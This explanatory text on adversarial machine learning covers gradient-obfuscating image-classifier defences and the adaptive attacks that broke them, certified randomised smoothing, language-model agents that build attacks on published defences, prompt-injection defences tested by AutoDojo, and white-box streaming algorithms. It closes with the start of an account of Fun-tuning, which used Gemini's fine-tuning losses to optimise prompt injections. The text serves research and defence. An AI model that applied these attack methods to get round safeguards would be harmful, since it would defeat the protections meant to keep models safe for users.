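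A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb, even after giving the program nine stones. Ke explained that people had first used a very weak AI against a strong one and then found that humans could do the same, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This sounds like the ring attack and matches what Pelrine did in 2022. But Ke didn't name the technique or the version of the program, so his remarks don't show whether the newest KataGo networks can still lose this way.

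## Image classifiers whose defences hid their gradients

KataGo's repairs worked against the attacks its developers had prepared for but failed against new ones. The same thing had happened years earlier with defences for image classifiers, where attackers knew everything about the model, including its weights. Many of these defences appeared to work even against such attackers, but most of those had only made the gradient useless for finding the model's errors, without correcting them.

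### How a gradient attack works

An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and returns a probability for each possible label. The attacker starts with a picture x that has the correct label y and wants to change it slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

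xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size, and Proj pulls back any number that has moved further from the original than allowed. The attack uses only the signs of the gradient. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly allow each one to change by up to 8, which is hard for a person to see.

Attacking the four-number model in the worked example took only one step, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so attackers take hundreds or thousands of small steps.

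A defender can disable this attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. Suppose the four-number model first rounds each number in its input to the nearest tenth. Changing a number from 1 to 1.01 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack never leaves its starting point. But the input (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) still scores −0.5, and the model still rejects it. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient.

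### Three ways to lose a gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that hide a classifier's gradients, intentionally or not. They described three forms and found a way around each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step, such as rounding, that has no usable slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network as usual, but when they calculated the gradient, they replaced the step that had no usable slope with a similar smooth function.

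Some defences produce stochastic gradients by randomly altering the picture or the network each time the classifier runs, for instance by resizing the picture. A gradient computed from one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradients from several draws. Against a defence that randomly switched off parts of the network, averaging ten draws at each step was enough for the attack to succeed. The attacker has to know what kinds of random change are possible, but not which one will come up.

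Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs a network many times, feeding each output back in, typically to "clean" a picture before classifying it. The gradient is then a product of many factors, so it can shrink to almost nothing or grow uselessly large. If each of 50 passes halves it, for example, about a quadrillionth remains. The attacker can substitute a simple function for the whole cleaning process, or search only among pictures that cleaning would leave unchanged.

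### What became of the nine defences

Athalye and colleagues tested these attacks on the defences in nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper described its defence as able to withstand white-box attacks, but none included a mathematical proof. The table gives the share of pictures each classifier still labelled correctly under the new attacks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, ImageNet of larger photographs in a thousand, and MNIST of handwritten digits.

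| Defence | Gradient problem | Pictures | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbouring inputs | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | Shattered, randomised | ImageNet | 0% |
| Switching off parts of the network at random | Randomised | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomised | ImageNet | 0% |
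| PixelDefend (cleans the picture) | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN (cleans the picture) | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The original papers had reported much better results for several of these. Thermometer encoding fell from 50% to zero, PixelDefend from 46% to 9%, and the best input transformations from over 60% to zero. The random resizing paper had reported 32.8% and dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Only the two defences based on adversarial training kept their reported robustness, and for the cascade version that was already low, even against changes half the usual size.

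The original authors and Athalye's team assumed the same access to the models, but only Athalye's team used what they knew about each defence to design the attack.

Keeping the models secret would not have protected them well either. Thermometer encoding's designers tested it in combination with adversarial training. Their white-box attack followed a broken gradient and left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples built on a different model, without access to the defended one, lowered it to 67%.

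Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as one of five warning signs. The others are that one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, that random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, that allowing larger changes to the image doesn't help the attacker, and that attacks sometimes fail even when the changes are unlimited. Researchers began to use the list as a test that defences could pass. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still be hiding its gradient.

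Hidden gradients can also harm the defender, because adversarial training requires strong attacks and those computed from a broken gradient are weak. Under the new attack, the network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, while the network with adversarial training alone kept 47%.

### Why a test by uninformed attackers misleads

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier gets right against the worst attack the rules allow. Nobody can try every attack, so a test can only give an upper limit on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 30 pictures out of 100, and a second attack fools it on a different 30. Each test alone gives 70%, but an attacker who can use both reduces accuracy to 40%. Adding a hundred more attacks that all fail for the same reason would not make the estimate more accurate. An attacker who understands the defence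 is more likely to find an attack that succeeds.

The proportion of new defences that their authors tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of the newer defences and got around all of them using only well-known techniques. All but one of the teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

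Researchers had often described their earlier tests as adaptive when they had only reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without fitting it to the new one. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that added noise to a picture and flagged it if the classifier's scores changed unusually much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. But the standard attacks they used produce pictures that the classifier either labels with abnormal confidence or only just gets wrong, and both kinds are easy to detect. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another category. After they also adjusted the attack to account for the noise, the classifier got every picture wrong and the detector caught none.

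Another of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, was designed to hide its gradient. Each layer kept only its largest activations and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture could make the scores jump. Its designers reported 50% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by sampling 20,000 random points around each picture and estimating the average slope. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

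Tests by uninformed attackers show how a defence performs against someone who doesn't know it exists or hasn't studied it, but that ignorance may not last. In these cases, exposure led to the correction of the robustness claims, since the code of all thirteen defences was public or available on request. Two years earlier, only four of the nine teams had released complete code.

### A defence that survives full exposure

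Randomised smoothing also relies on random noise, but its robustness comes with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that this label can't change as long as the attacker's total change to the picture is smaller than

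R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is a distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means stronger noise. The base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left.

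Let σ be 0.5, pA 0.9 and pB 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28,

R ≈ 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof is based on the base classifier that would be easiest to attack given those probabilities, which is one with a flat boundary between the two labels. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on one side of a flat boundary, the picture itself is 1.28 standard deviations from it, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the picture by less than that, more than half of its noisy copies still fall on the same side, so the label doesn't change. No general guarantee based on these probabilities could cover a larger distance, because a base classifier with a flat boundary would fail just beyond 0.64.

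The proof for randomised smoothing holds even if attackers know the weights, the noise level σ and the theorem, provided they can't predict the noise itself. Earlier randomised defences relied on a single random draw to confuse attackers, who got past them by averaging over many draws. Randomised smoothing already averages over many draws to make its prediction, and the theorem applies to that average.

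Smoothing doesn't automatically remove a weakness, however. It leaves a linear classifier unchanged. The input (1, 1, 1, 1) in the worked example lies 0.5/√30 ≈ 0.09 from the boundary, and smoothing would certify only that distance. Certifying larger distances requires a base classifier that stays accurate on noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures.

### What the guarantee leaves out

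The certified distances are small. On ImageNet, 49% of pictures had the correct label and a guarantee out to a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel picture, moves each colour value by about a third of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. The standard attack can change each value by up to 8 steps, which adds up to a distance of about 12 for a picture of that size and 1.7 for a small CIFAR-10 picture, so a certificate for 0.64 doesn't cover it in either case.

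Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger distances but lowers accuracy. At a distance of 3, the share of pictures that were both correctly labelled and certified fell to 12%. The classifier that did best at this distance labelled 44% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 67% for the one that did best at 0.5.

The theorem also covers only one way of measuring a change. A change that looks minor to a person, such as a slight shift in the whole picture's brightness, can be far outside the certified distance. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues that defeats certified defences. Such an attack has to work outside the theorem's conditions, so it doesn't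 disprove the theorem. The guarantee also doesn't cover whether a label is correct, so the smoothed classifier can be reliably wrong.

Nobody knows pA and pB exactly in practice, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet picture. This took 110 seconds per picture and left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. Labelling a picture without certifying the result took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier declined to answer 12% of the time. An attacker who can't change the label may still be able to make the classifier decline much more often.

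### White-box robustness since then

*RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of robust classifiers, responds to this history by excluding classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop on each input. These exclusions correspond closely to the three forms of obfuscated gradient. They allow every entry to be tested with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, though the organisers also welcome adaptive attacks that lower an entry's score.

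Progress has been slow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in the main ranking, which allows changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. In late 2020, RobustBench listed accuracy on altered pictures as 0% for an undefended model, 44.04% for the adversarially trained model from the 2018 conference and 65.87% for the leader. The project's description on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page puts the leader at 73.71%, with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. That model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust models in this ranking, none published after 2024. After years of work with full access to the models, the best one still misclassifies more than a quarter of the altered pictures.

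These figures depend on the attack and the kind of change made to the image. In the 2020 ranking, a k-Winners-Take-All network scored 18.5%, but Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of another network with the same defence to almost zero. In a test on foggy pictures, an ordinary model scored 74.4%, while three robust models scored between 22% and 39%. Across a wider set of corruptions, however, adversarial training helps on average.

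### AI agents that attack the defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could build such attacks. It includes 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simpler ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how far it may change them. It breaks the defence if its changes cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered pictures.

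In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 of them running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. The agent never found the right fix for a defence whose gradient pointed in useless directions. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated software library.

Carlini and colleagues reported higher scores in the July 2025 conference version.

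| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These are the latest published scores, and current models would probably do better. Some of the successes may not count against the original defences, because the researchers sometimes tested simplified defences or used poor settings. Previously, a weak defence could go unchallenged until an expert took an interest. But in the first version an attempt cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so anyone with the code can try, including the designer before publication.

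### Why language models are harder

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that image classifiers were the easy case. Researchers could define exactly what counted as an error and how far an attacker could change a picture. A language model's developers want it to avoid harmful answers, which nobody can define precisely, and an attacker may write any prompt. Prompts have no obvious counterpart to the limit of 8 steps per colour value, so there is no region for a certificate to cover.

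Gradients are also less useful for attacking language models, because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a colour value, and has to replace it with another word. In early 2025 people still found better attacks than automated methods did. Without strong automated attacks, the defender can't easily generate the worst cases for adversarial training. Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the attack may fool that model as well.

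Secrecy also makes robustness harder to measure. Companies change their closed models without announcing it, so an outsider can't tell whether an attack stopped working because the model became more robust or because the company blocked that particular attack. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand robustness study smaller, precisely defined problems, but they accept that looser demonstrations are useful when a danger is immediate.

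Automated attacks have improved since then. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised white-box attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a similar result to that of the image defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to the summary in *AutoDojo* (2026), attackers with full knowledge of many published defences achieved high success rates.

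*AutoDojo* also tested ten defences against prompt injection. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of them kept the success rate of a fixed set of attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against all of those five except Progent. Defences built into the system around the model, instead of into its prompt or an input filter, generally gave the best protection.

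## Image classifiers that announce their defences, and algorithms whose random choices are visible

Attackers defeated most gradient-hiding defences by studying how each one worked. A company could respond by keeping secret how it protects its model, or whether it protects it at all. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much attackers gain from learning only whether an image classifier has a defence against adversarial examples. They concluded that disclosing this can make the classifier less secure, but the loss of security they found is small, and it disappears if the company can pick its model at random and hide only the outcome of each pick.

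### Attacks built on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate, a model of their own, and submits them to the target. Fenaux and colleagues chose this kind of attack because it needs neither the target's weights nor any practice queries, so it remains possible when a company keeps its weights secret and limits how many queries each user makes. The attacker has to choose between an ordinary surrogate and one that has been hardened, for instance by adversarial training.

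The researchers ran nine published attacks on 181 models, 92 undefended and 89 defended, using 18 of the models as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 steps in CIFAR-10 pictures and 4 in ImageNet pictures. The table shows the share of pictures the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Pictures | Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
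|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

On average, attackers did better when the surrogate matched the target. On CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate raised the error that the attacks added to defended targets from 2.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Two of the nine attacks went against this pattern on ImageNet, but they were the weakest.

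The surrogate did not need the same defence as the target, or even a good one. The researchers compared ten defended surrogates of very different robustness and found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and how well its adversarial examples transferred. An attacker can therefore benefit from knowing that the target has a defence, even without knowing which one.

Earlier tests of transfer attacks mostly missed this because they used only undefended surrogates. The most effective attack on defended CIFAR-10 models raised error by 4.6 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. As with the gradient-hiding defences, the defence looked stronger than it was because the attackers in the tests had not adapted to it.

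### The price of disclosure

Fenaux and colleagues treated the choice of models as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of pictures the target gets wrong, and the defender loses the same amount. These are the payoffs on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of the stronger attacks.

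| Attacker's surrogate | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender has to announce its choice, it picks the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. If the defender announced an undefended model instead, the attacker would use an undefended surrogate and the error rate would be 58.16%.

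A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by choosing at random. Let q be the probability of running the undefended model. The attacker's expected payoff is then

- with an undefended surrogate, 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q
- with a defended surrogate, 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker will use whichever surrogate gives the higher payoff, so the defender wants to minimise the larger of the two payoffs. A higher q raises one and lowers the other, so the best q makes them equal. This gives 29.72q = 6.40, or q ≈ 0.2153. The defender should therefore run the undefended model 21.53% of the time, which gives the attacker a payoff of 36.41 − 1.57 × 0.2153 ≈ 36.07 with either surrogate.

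Disclosure therefore leaves this defender worse off by 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test pictures. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both sets of pictures. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. With VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, for example, a defended model makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the defender has no reason to run anything else, and hiding the choice would not help. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points through disclosure on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

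Even these small figures overstate the loss of robustness, because the payoffs include mistakes that the models make without any attack. Under VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate, undefended ImageNet models had an error rate of 34.84%, against 36.41% for defended ones. On unaltered pictures the rates were 24.22% and 28.34%, so the attack added 10.62 points to the undefended models' errors and 8.07 to the defended models'. The undefended model is worth running some of the time because it classifies unaltered pictures more accurately, not because it resists this attack better. Subtracting the ordinary errors from all the payoffs leaves a loss from disclosure in only four of the 18 cases, and the largest loss falls from 1.04 to about 0.27 points. A company choosing which model to run has good reason to count all errors, as Fenaux and colleagues did, but most of the loss they measured is lower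 accuracy on unaltered pictures.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

The comparison between secrecy and disclosure also changes two things at once, because the secretive defender may choose a model at random, while the open one must settle on a single model and announce it. Fenaux and colleagues state this restriction and note that, under it, knowing the defender's choice can never hurt the attacker. But a company could also be open by announcing the probability of each model and then choosing one at random.

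Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains why this is different. A player who commits to a random mixture of actions reveals only the probabilities, whereas one who draws an action at random and then commits to it also reveals the result, and so gains nothing from the draw.

Suppose the company announces that it will send each picture to an undefended model with probability 21.53% and otherwise to a defended one. An attacker who knows these odds still expects 36.07 with either surrogate, so publishing them doesn't hurt the defender.

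This holds in every zero-sum game between two players with a finite number of options. Let E(p, q) be the attacker's expected payoff when the attacker uses an undefended surrogate with probability p. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928, implies that

min_q max_p E(p, q) = max_p min_q E(p, q).

On the left, the defender announces q and the attacker responds with the best p. On the right, the attacker announces p and the defender responds. Since the two sides are equal, a player who picks the right mixture loses nothing by announcing it first. (In games that are not zero-sum, an announcement can change the outcome.)

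The image classifiers therefore fit Kerckhoffs's principle better than the paper's conclusion suggests. The company can publish the models, the defence and the probabilities. Only the result of the random draw has to stay secret, because it serves as the key. The company can make a new draw for every picture, as randomised smoothing does with its noise.

A company that always defends its model without saying so gains only while attackers guess wrong. An attacker can guess that the model is defended and still get 36.41. One who uses an undefended surrogate against the defended model gets 30.01, which is 6.40 points less. This benefit is far larger than the 0.34 points from the game, and it may be real for now, since attack developers have usually tested with undefended surrogates. But the company can't control when attackers switch to defended ones, and Fenaux and colleagues have now published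 a reason for them to do so.

Random choice has practical limits too. The company has to maintain both models and make a fresh draw for each picture. If it drew once and ran the same model for a year, attackers could send test pictures to find out which model it was. In the game, the attacker gets only one try, but someone who can submit the same picture ten times has a 91% chance of reaching the undefended model at least once.

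A company may also be unable to maintain every model it would like to include in the mixture. *Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (2024) deals with players who can mix only a limited number of options. The minimax equality then no longer holds, so going first can be a disadvantage. The open defender in the classifier game is the extreme case, with only one option. Fenaux and colleagues expect that mixing several very different defences would help more than mixing a defended model with an undefended one. If so, an attacker would also gain more from seeing the draw.

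### Algorithms whose random choices are visible

Computer scientists have worked out in some detail what happens when the attacker also sees the random draws, but for streaming algorithms, which are much simpler programs than image classifiers. A streaming algorithm reads a long sequence one item at a time, in a single pass, and answers a question about the whole sequence using much less memory than storing it would take. An internet provider might use one to monitor traffic that is too heavy to record.

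Suppose there are n possible kinds of item, and let f_i be the number of times that kind i has appeared. Many questions about a stream concern its frequency moments,

F_p = f_1^p + f_2^p + … + f_n^p.

F_0 is the number of distinct kinds that have appeared, if kinds with a count of zero contribute nothing. F_1 is the total number of items. F_2, the sum of the squared counts, is large when a few kinds dominate the stream, so a sudden rise may indicate an attack on a network.

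Keeping a separate count for every kind takes memory proportional to n. A method by Alon, Matias and Szegedy, the random-sign sketch, estimates F_2 with one number. It gives each kind a random sign s_i, either +1 or −1, and keeps a running total Z. Whenever an item of kind i arrives, it adds s_i to Z. The estimate is Z². Multiplying out the square gives

Z² = Σ f_i² + Σ_{i≠j} s_i s_j f_i f_j.

If the signs are random and independent of the data, each product s_i s_j is as likely to be +1 as −1. The second sum then averages to zero, and the estimate is right on average.

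Take two kinds of item, with one item of each. The true sum of squares is 1² + 1² = 2. If the signs are equal, Z is 2 or −2 and the estimate is 4. If they differ, Z is 0 and so is the estimate. Each case has probability one half, so the average is 2. (In practice, programmers combine many such sketches to get a reliable answer.)

If the attacker can see that the signs are (+1, −1), it can make the estimate 0 with certainty by sending one item of each kind. Sending a million of each still gives 0, although the true value is two trillion. With more kinds to choose from, the attacker can also make the estimate far too high. Sending 1,000 items, each of a different kind with the sign +1, gives an estimate of 1,000,000 when the true value is 1,000.

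Adding more sketches doesn't solve the problem. The attacker needs every sketch's total to be zero, which gives one equation per sketch. If there are more kinds of item than sketches, these equations always have a solution other than an empty stream, and anyone who knows the signs can calculate one. Some counts in the solution may be negative, so this attack applies to streams that allow deletions as well as insertions. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, point out the same weakness in random projections, which compress long lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them.

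Keeping the signs secret helps against an attacker who fixes the whole stream in advance, but it helps less against one who adapts to the algorithm's answers, because those answers gradually reveal the signs. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes such attacks on every method that, like this one, stores only fixed weighted sums of the counts. The attacker can use queries to recover what the defender has hidden, as in the worked example with the four-number model.

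### The white-box streaming model

Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues (2022), in *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model*, set out the rules for an attacker who sees everything. In each round:

1. The attacker chooses the next item, knowing the algorithm's memory and all the random bits it has used so far.
2. The algorithm draws fresh random bits, updates its memory and gives an answer.
3. The attacker sees the answer, the new memory and the new random bits.

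The attacker wins if the algorithm ever gives a wrong answer, usually an estimate outside an allowed range. The algorithm has no secret key, but the attacker must choose each item before the algorithm draws the random bits for that round.

Such exposure can happen without a break-in. A central server may send its random parameters to remote users so that they can compress their data before sending it back, and one of those users may be malicious. The algorithm may also run on somebody else's machine. Efremenko, Kol and colleagues note in *White-Box Adversarial Streaming Lower Bounds Beyond Two-Party Communication* that deliberately publishing the memory would let people who contribute data check that the algorithm processed it correctly.

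### How much memory exposure costs

For many questions, an algorithm that must withstand this attacker needs about as much memory as one that makes no random choices. The table compares the memory needed against an attacker who fixes the stream in advance with that needed against one who sees everything and has unlimited computing power. It leaves out constant factors and, in most entries, logarithmic ones.

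| Task | Stream fixed in advance | Attacker sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate F_p, for p up to 2 except 1 | A power of log n | n |
| Estimate F_p, for p above 2 | n^(1 − 2/p) | n |
| Estimate the length of the longest increasing subsequence | Unknown, between log n and √n | √n |
| Count n items approximately | log log n | log log n |

For frequency moments, Ajtai and colleagues proved that estimates closer than a certain constant factor need memory proportional to n, but left open whether rougher estimates might need less. In 2026, Efremenko and colleagues proved the same bound for every constant factor, so even an algorithm whose answer may be wrong by a factor of 1,000 needs memory proportional to n. In the third row, n is the length of the stream, and the task is to find the largest number of items one can pick out, in order, so that each is larger than the last. Gal, Kol and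 colleagues (2026), in *Optimal White-Box Adversarial Streaming Lower Bounds for Approximating LIS Length*, proved that an estimate within a factor of 1.1 needs memory of about √n, which is what the best known method without randomness uses.

When streams contain only insertions, some algorithms for these tasks can withstand an attacker who sees only their answers, using almost as little memory as if the stream were fixed in advance. They rarely change their answer, so they reveal little about their random choices. Going from black-box to white-box access thus raises the memory needed to estimate F_2 from a power of log n to n. These theorems cover every possible algorithm, whereas the football and Go experiments measured how much access helped particular attackers.

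Ajtai and colleagues proved their result by splitting the stream between two people. Alice and Bob each have a list of half the n kinds, and their lists are either identical or differ substantially. Alice feeds her list to the algorithm and passes its memory to Bob, who feeds in his own list. The stream contains noticeably more distinct kinds if the lists differ, so Bob can use a good estimate of F_0 to determine whether they match.

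Because the algorithm has to withstand an attacker who picks Bob's list after seeing Alice's random bits, some string of bits must work well for every list Bob could have. Alice can search for that string and always use it, so she no longer needs randomness. A similar argument shows that Bob doesn't need it either. But earlier work had shown that without randomness, Alice must send a message whose length is proportional to n, so the algorithm's memory must be that large too. If Alice and Bob could use random bits that the attacker couldn't see, Alice could send a short fingerprint of her list instead.

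Woodruff and Zhou give a version of the theorem for algorithms that can hide k random bits from the attacker. The memory must then be at least of order n/2^k, so each hidden bit halves the minimum that the theorem requires, and twenty reduce it by a factor of about a million. This doesn't prove that an algorithm can succeed with so short a secret. But when the stream is fixed in advance, the random-sign sketch needs only a short secret, because it can generate all its signs from a seed whose length grows with log n. If the seed stays secret, a few dozen or a few hundred bits can replace the memory otherwise needed for a billion counts.

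### Algorithms that withstand full exposure

An algorithm that makes no random choices and is right on every stream has nothing to fear from exposure. One example is the Misra-Gries algorithm, which finds the most common items. It keeps a fixed number of counters, say 99. When an item arrives that has a counter, the counter goes up by one. If it has no counter but one is free, the item takes it. Otherwise the algorithm lowers all 99 counters by one and frees any that reach zero. Each such step cancels 100 items, the new one and one from each counter, so it can happen at most once for every 100 items in the stream. Any kind that makes up more than 1% of the stream must therefore still have a counter at the end, whatever order the attacker chose. (A neural network usually makes no random choices when it classifies a picture either, but it isn't right on every picture, so this doesn't protect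 it.)

Other algorithms remain accurate because they make each random choice only after the attacker has acted. A Morris counter estimates how many items have arrived. It stores a small number c, and each new item raises c by one with probability 1/2^c, so the count is roughly 2^c. Counting to a billion exactly takes 30 bits, but c only has to reach about 30, which takes five bits, plus a few more for accuracy. An attacker who sees c can only decide whether to send another item, and can't predict whether that item will raise c. Random sampling, which keeps each item with a fixed probability, remains accurate for the same reason. Ajtai and colleagues combined both methods with Misra-Gries to find common items in very long streams with less memory than is possible without randomness.

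The random-sign sketch draws its signs at the start and reuses them throughout, so the attacker can design the whole stream around them. The classifier company would make the same mistake if it made one random draw and kept the result for a year.

Cryptography is a third way to protect these algorithms, at least against attackers with limited computing power. Ajtai and colleagues used it to estimate the number of distinct kinds of item in a stream with insertions and deletions. Suppose there are a million kinds, divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. For each block, the algorithm stores a short list of numbers, A·x mod q, where x lists the counts of the block's 1,000 kinds and A is a public table of random numbers with fewer rows than columns. At the end, it reports the number of blocks whose stored list isn't all zeros as its estimate.

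To hide a block's contents, the attacker has to find counts that are not all zero but for which A·x is zero mod q. Such counts exist because there are more possible inputs than outputs. Finding them when the counts must also be fairly small is the Short Integer Solution problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Solving it for a random A would be at least as hard as approximately solving the hardest cases of a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker can therefore know that the algorithm has this weakness but can't exploit it in any reasonable time. In exchange, the algorithm gives only a very rough answer. If 400 blocks are occupied, the true number of kinds could be anything from 400 to 400,000.

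*Improved Algorithms for White-Box Adversarial Streams* (2023) extends the approach. One of its algorithms recovers all the counts exactly if at most k of them are nonzero, and otherwise reports that there are too many. Its memory is proportional to k, apart from logarithmic factors, and it withstands attackers who can take up to about n^k steps. Woodruff and Zhou explain that some such limit is unavoidable because memory of that size has only about n^k possible states. An attacker with more time can therefore find two different streams that leave the algorithm in the same state, after which it can't distinguish them. Several of these methods assumed a public random function that everyone can consult but nobody has to store. *Fast White-Box Adversarial Streaming Without a Random Oracle* (2024) removes this assumption with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data.

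Bogdanov and colleagues applied the same idea to public random projections that compress n numbers to m, allowing only inputs made of whole numbers between −B and B. Some of these inputs shrink by a factor of about (2B + 1)^(n/m), which would ruin any distance measurement, but the methods the researchers found produce only inputs that shrink by about B√(n/m). If B = 1 and n is ten times m, these factors are 59,049 and about 3, ignoring constants and logarithms. The researchers proved that a class of methods that handle the numbers one at a time can't do much better. They also proved a weaker limit for all efficient methods, assuming certain lattice problems are hard.

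The result also applies to greyscale pictures, whose pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the assumption about lattices is right, a company could publish its projection and attackers still couldn't find pictures whose distances it distorts beyond a known limit. These are distances between pixel values, but Bogdanov and colleagues would also like to stop attackers from finding two pictures that show different things but that a machine-learning system represents almost identically. That would require a reliable way to turn differences in meaning into distances, which they leave as an open problem.

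## A fine-tuning service that leaked training losses

Companies that sell access to language models usually hide the weights, as the company in the classifier game did. But some of the extra features they offer customers return numbers from inside the model. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used one such feature of Gemini, Google's family of language models, to improve prompt injections without seeing any weights or gradients.

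### Loss, log-probability and fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole text y after a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products are tiny, so developers usually take the logarithm, which they call the log-probability or "logprob". The standard training loss is the log-probability with its sign reversed:

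L(y | x) = −log P(y | x) = −Σ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

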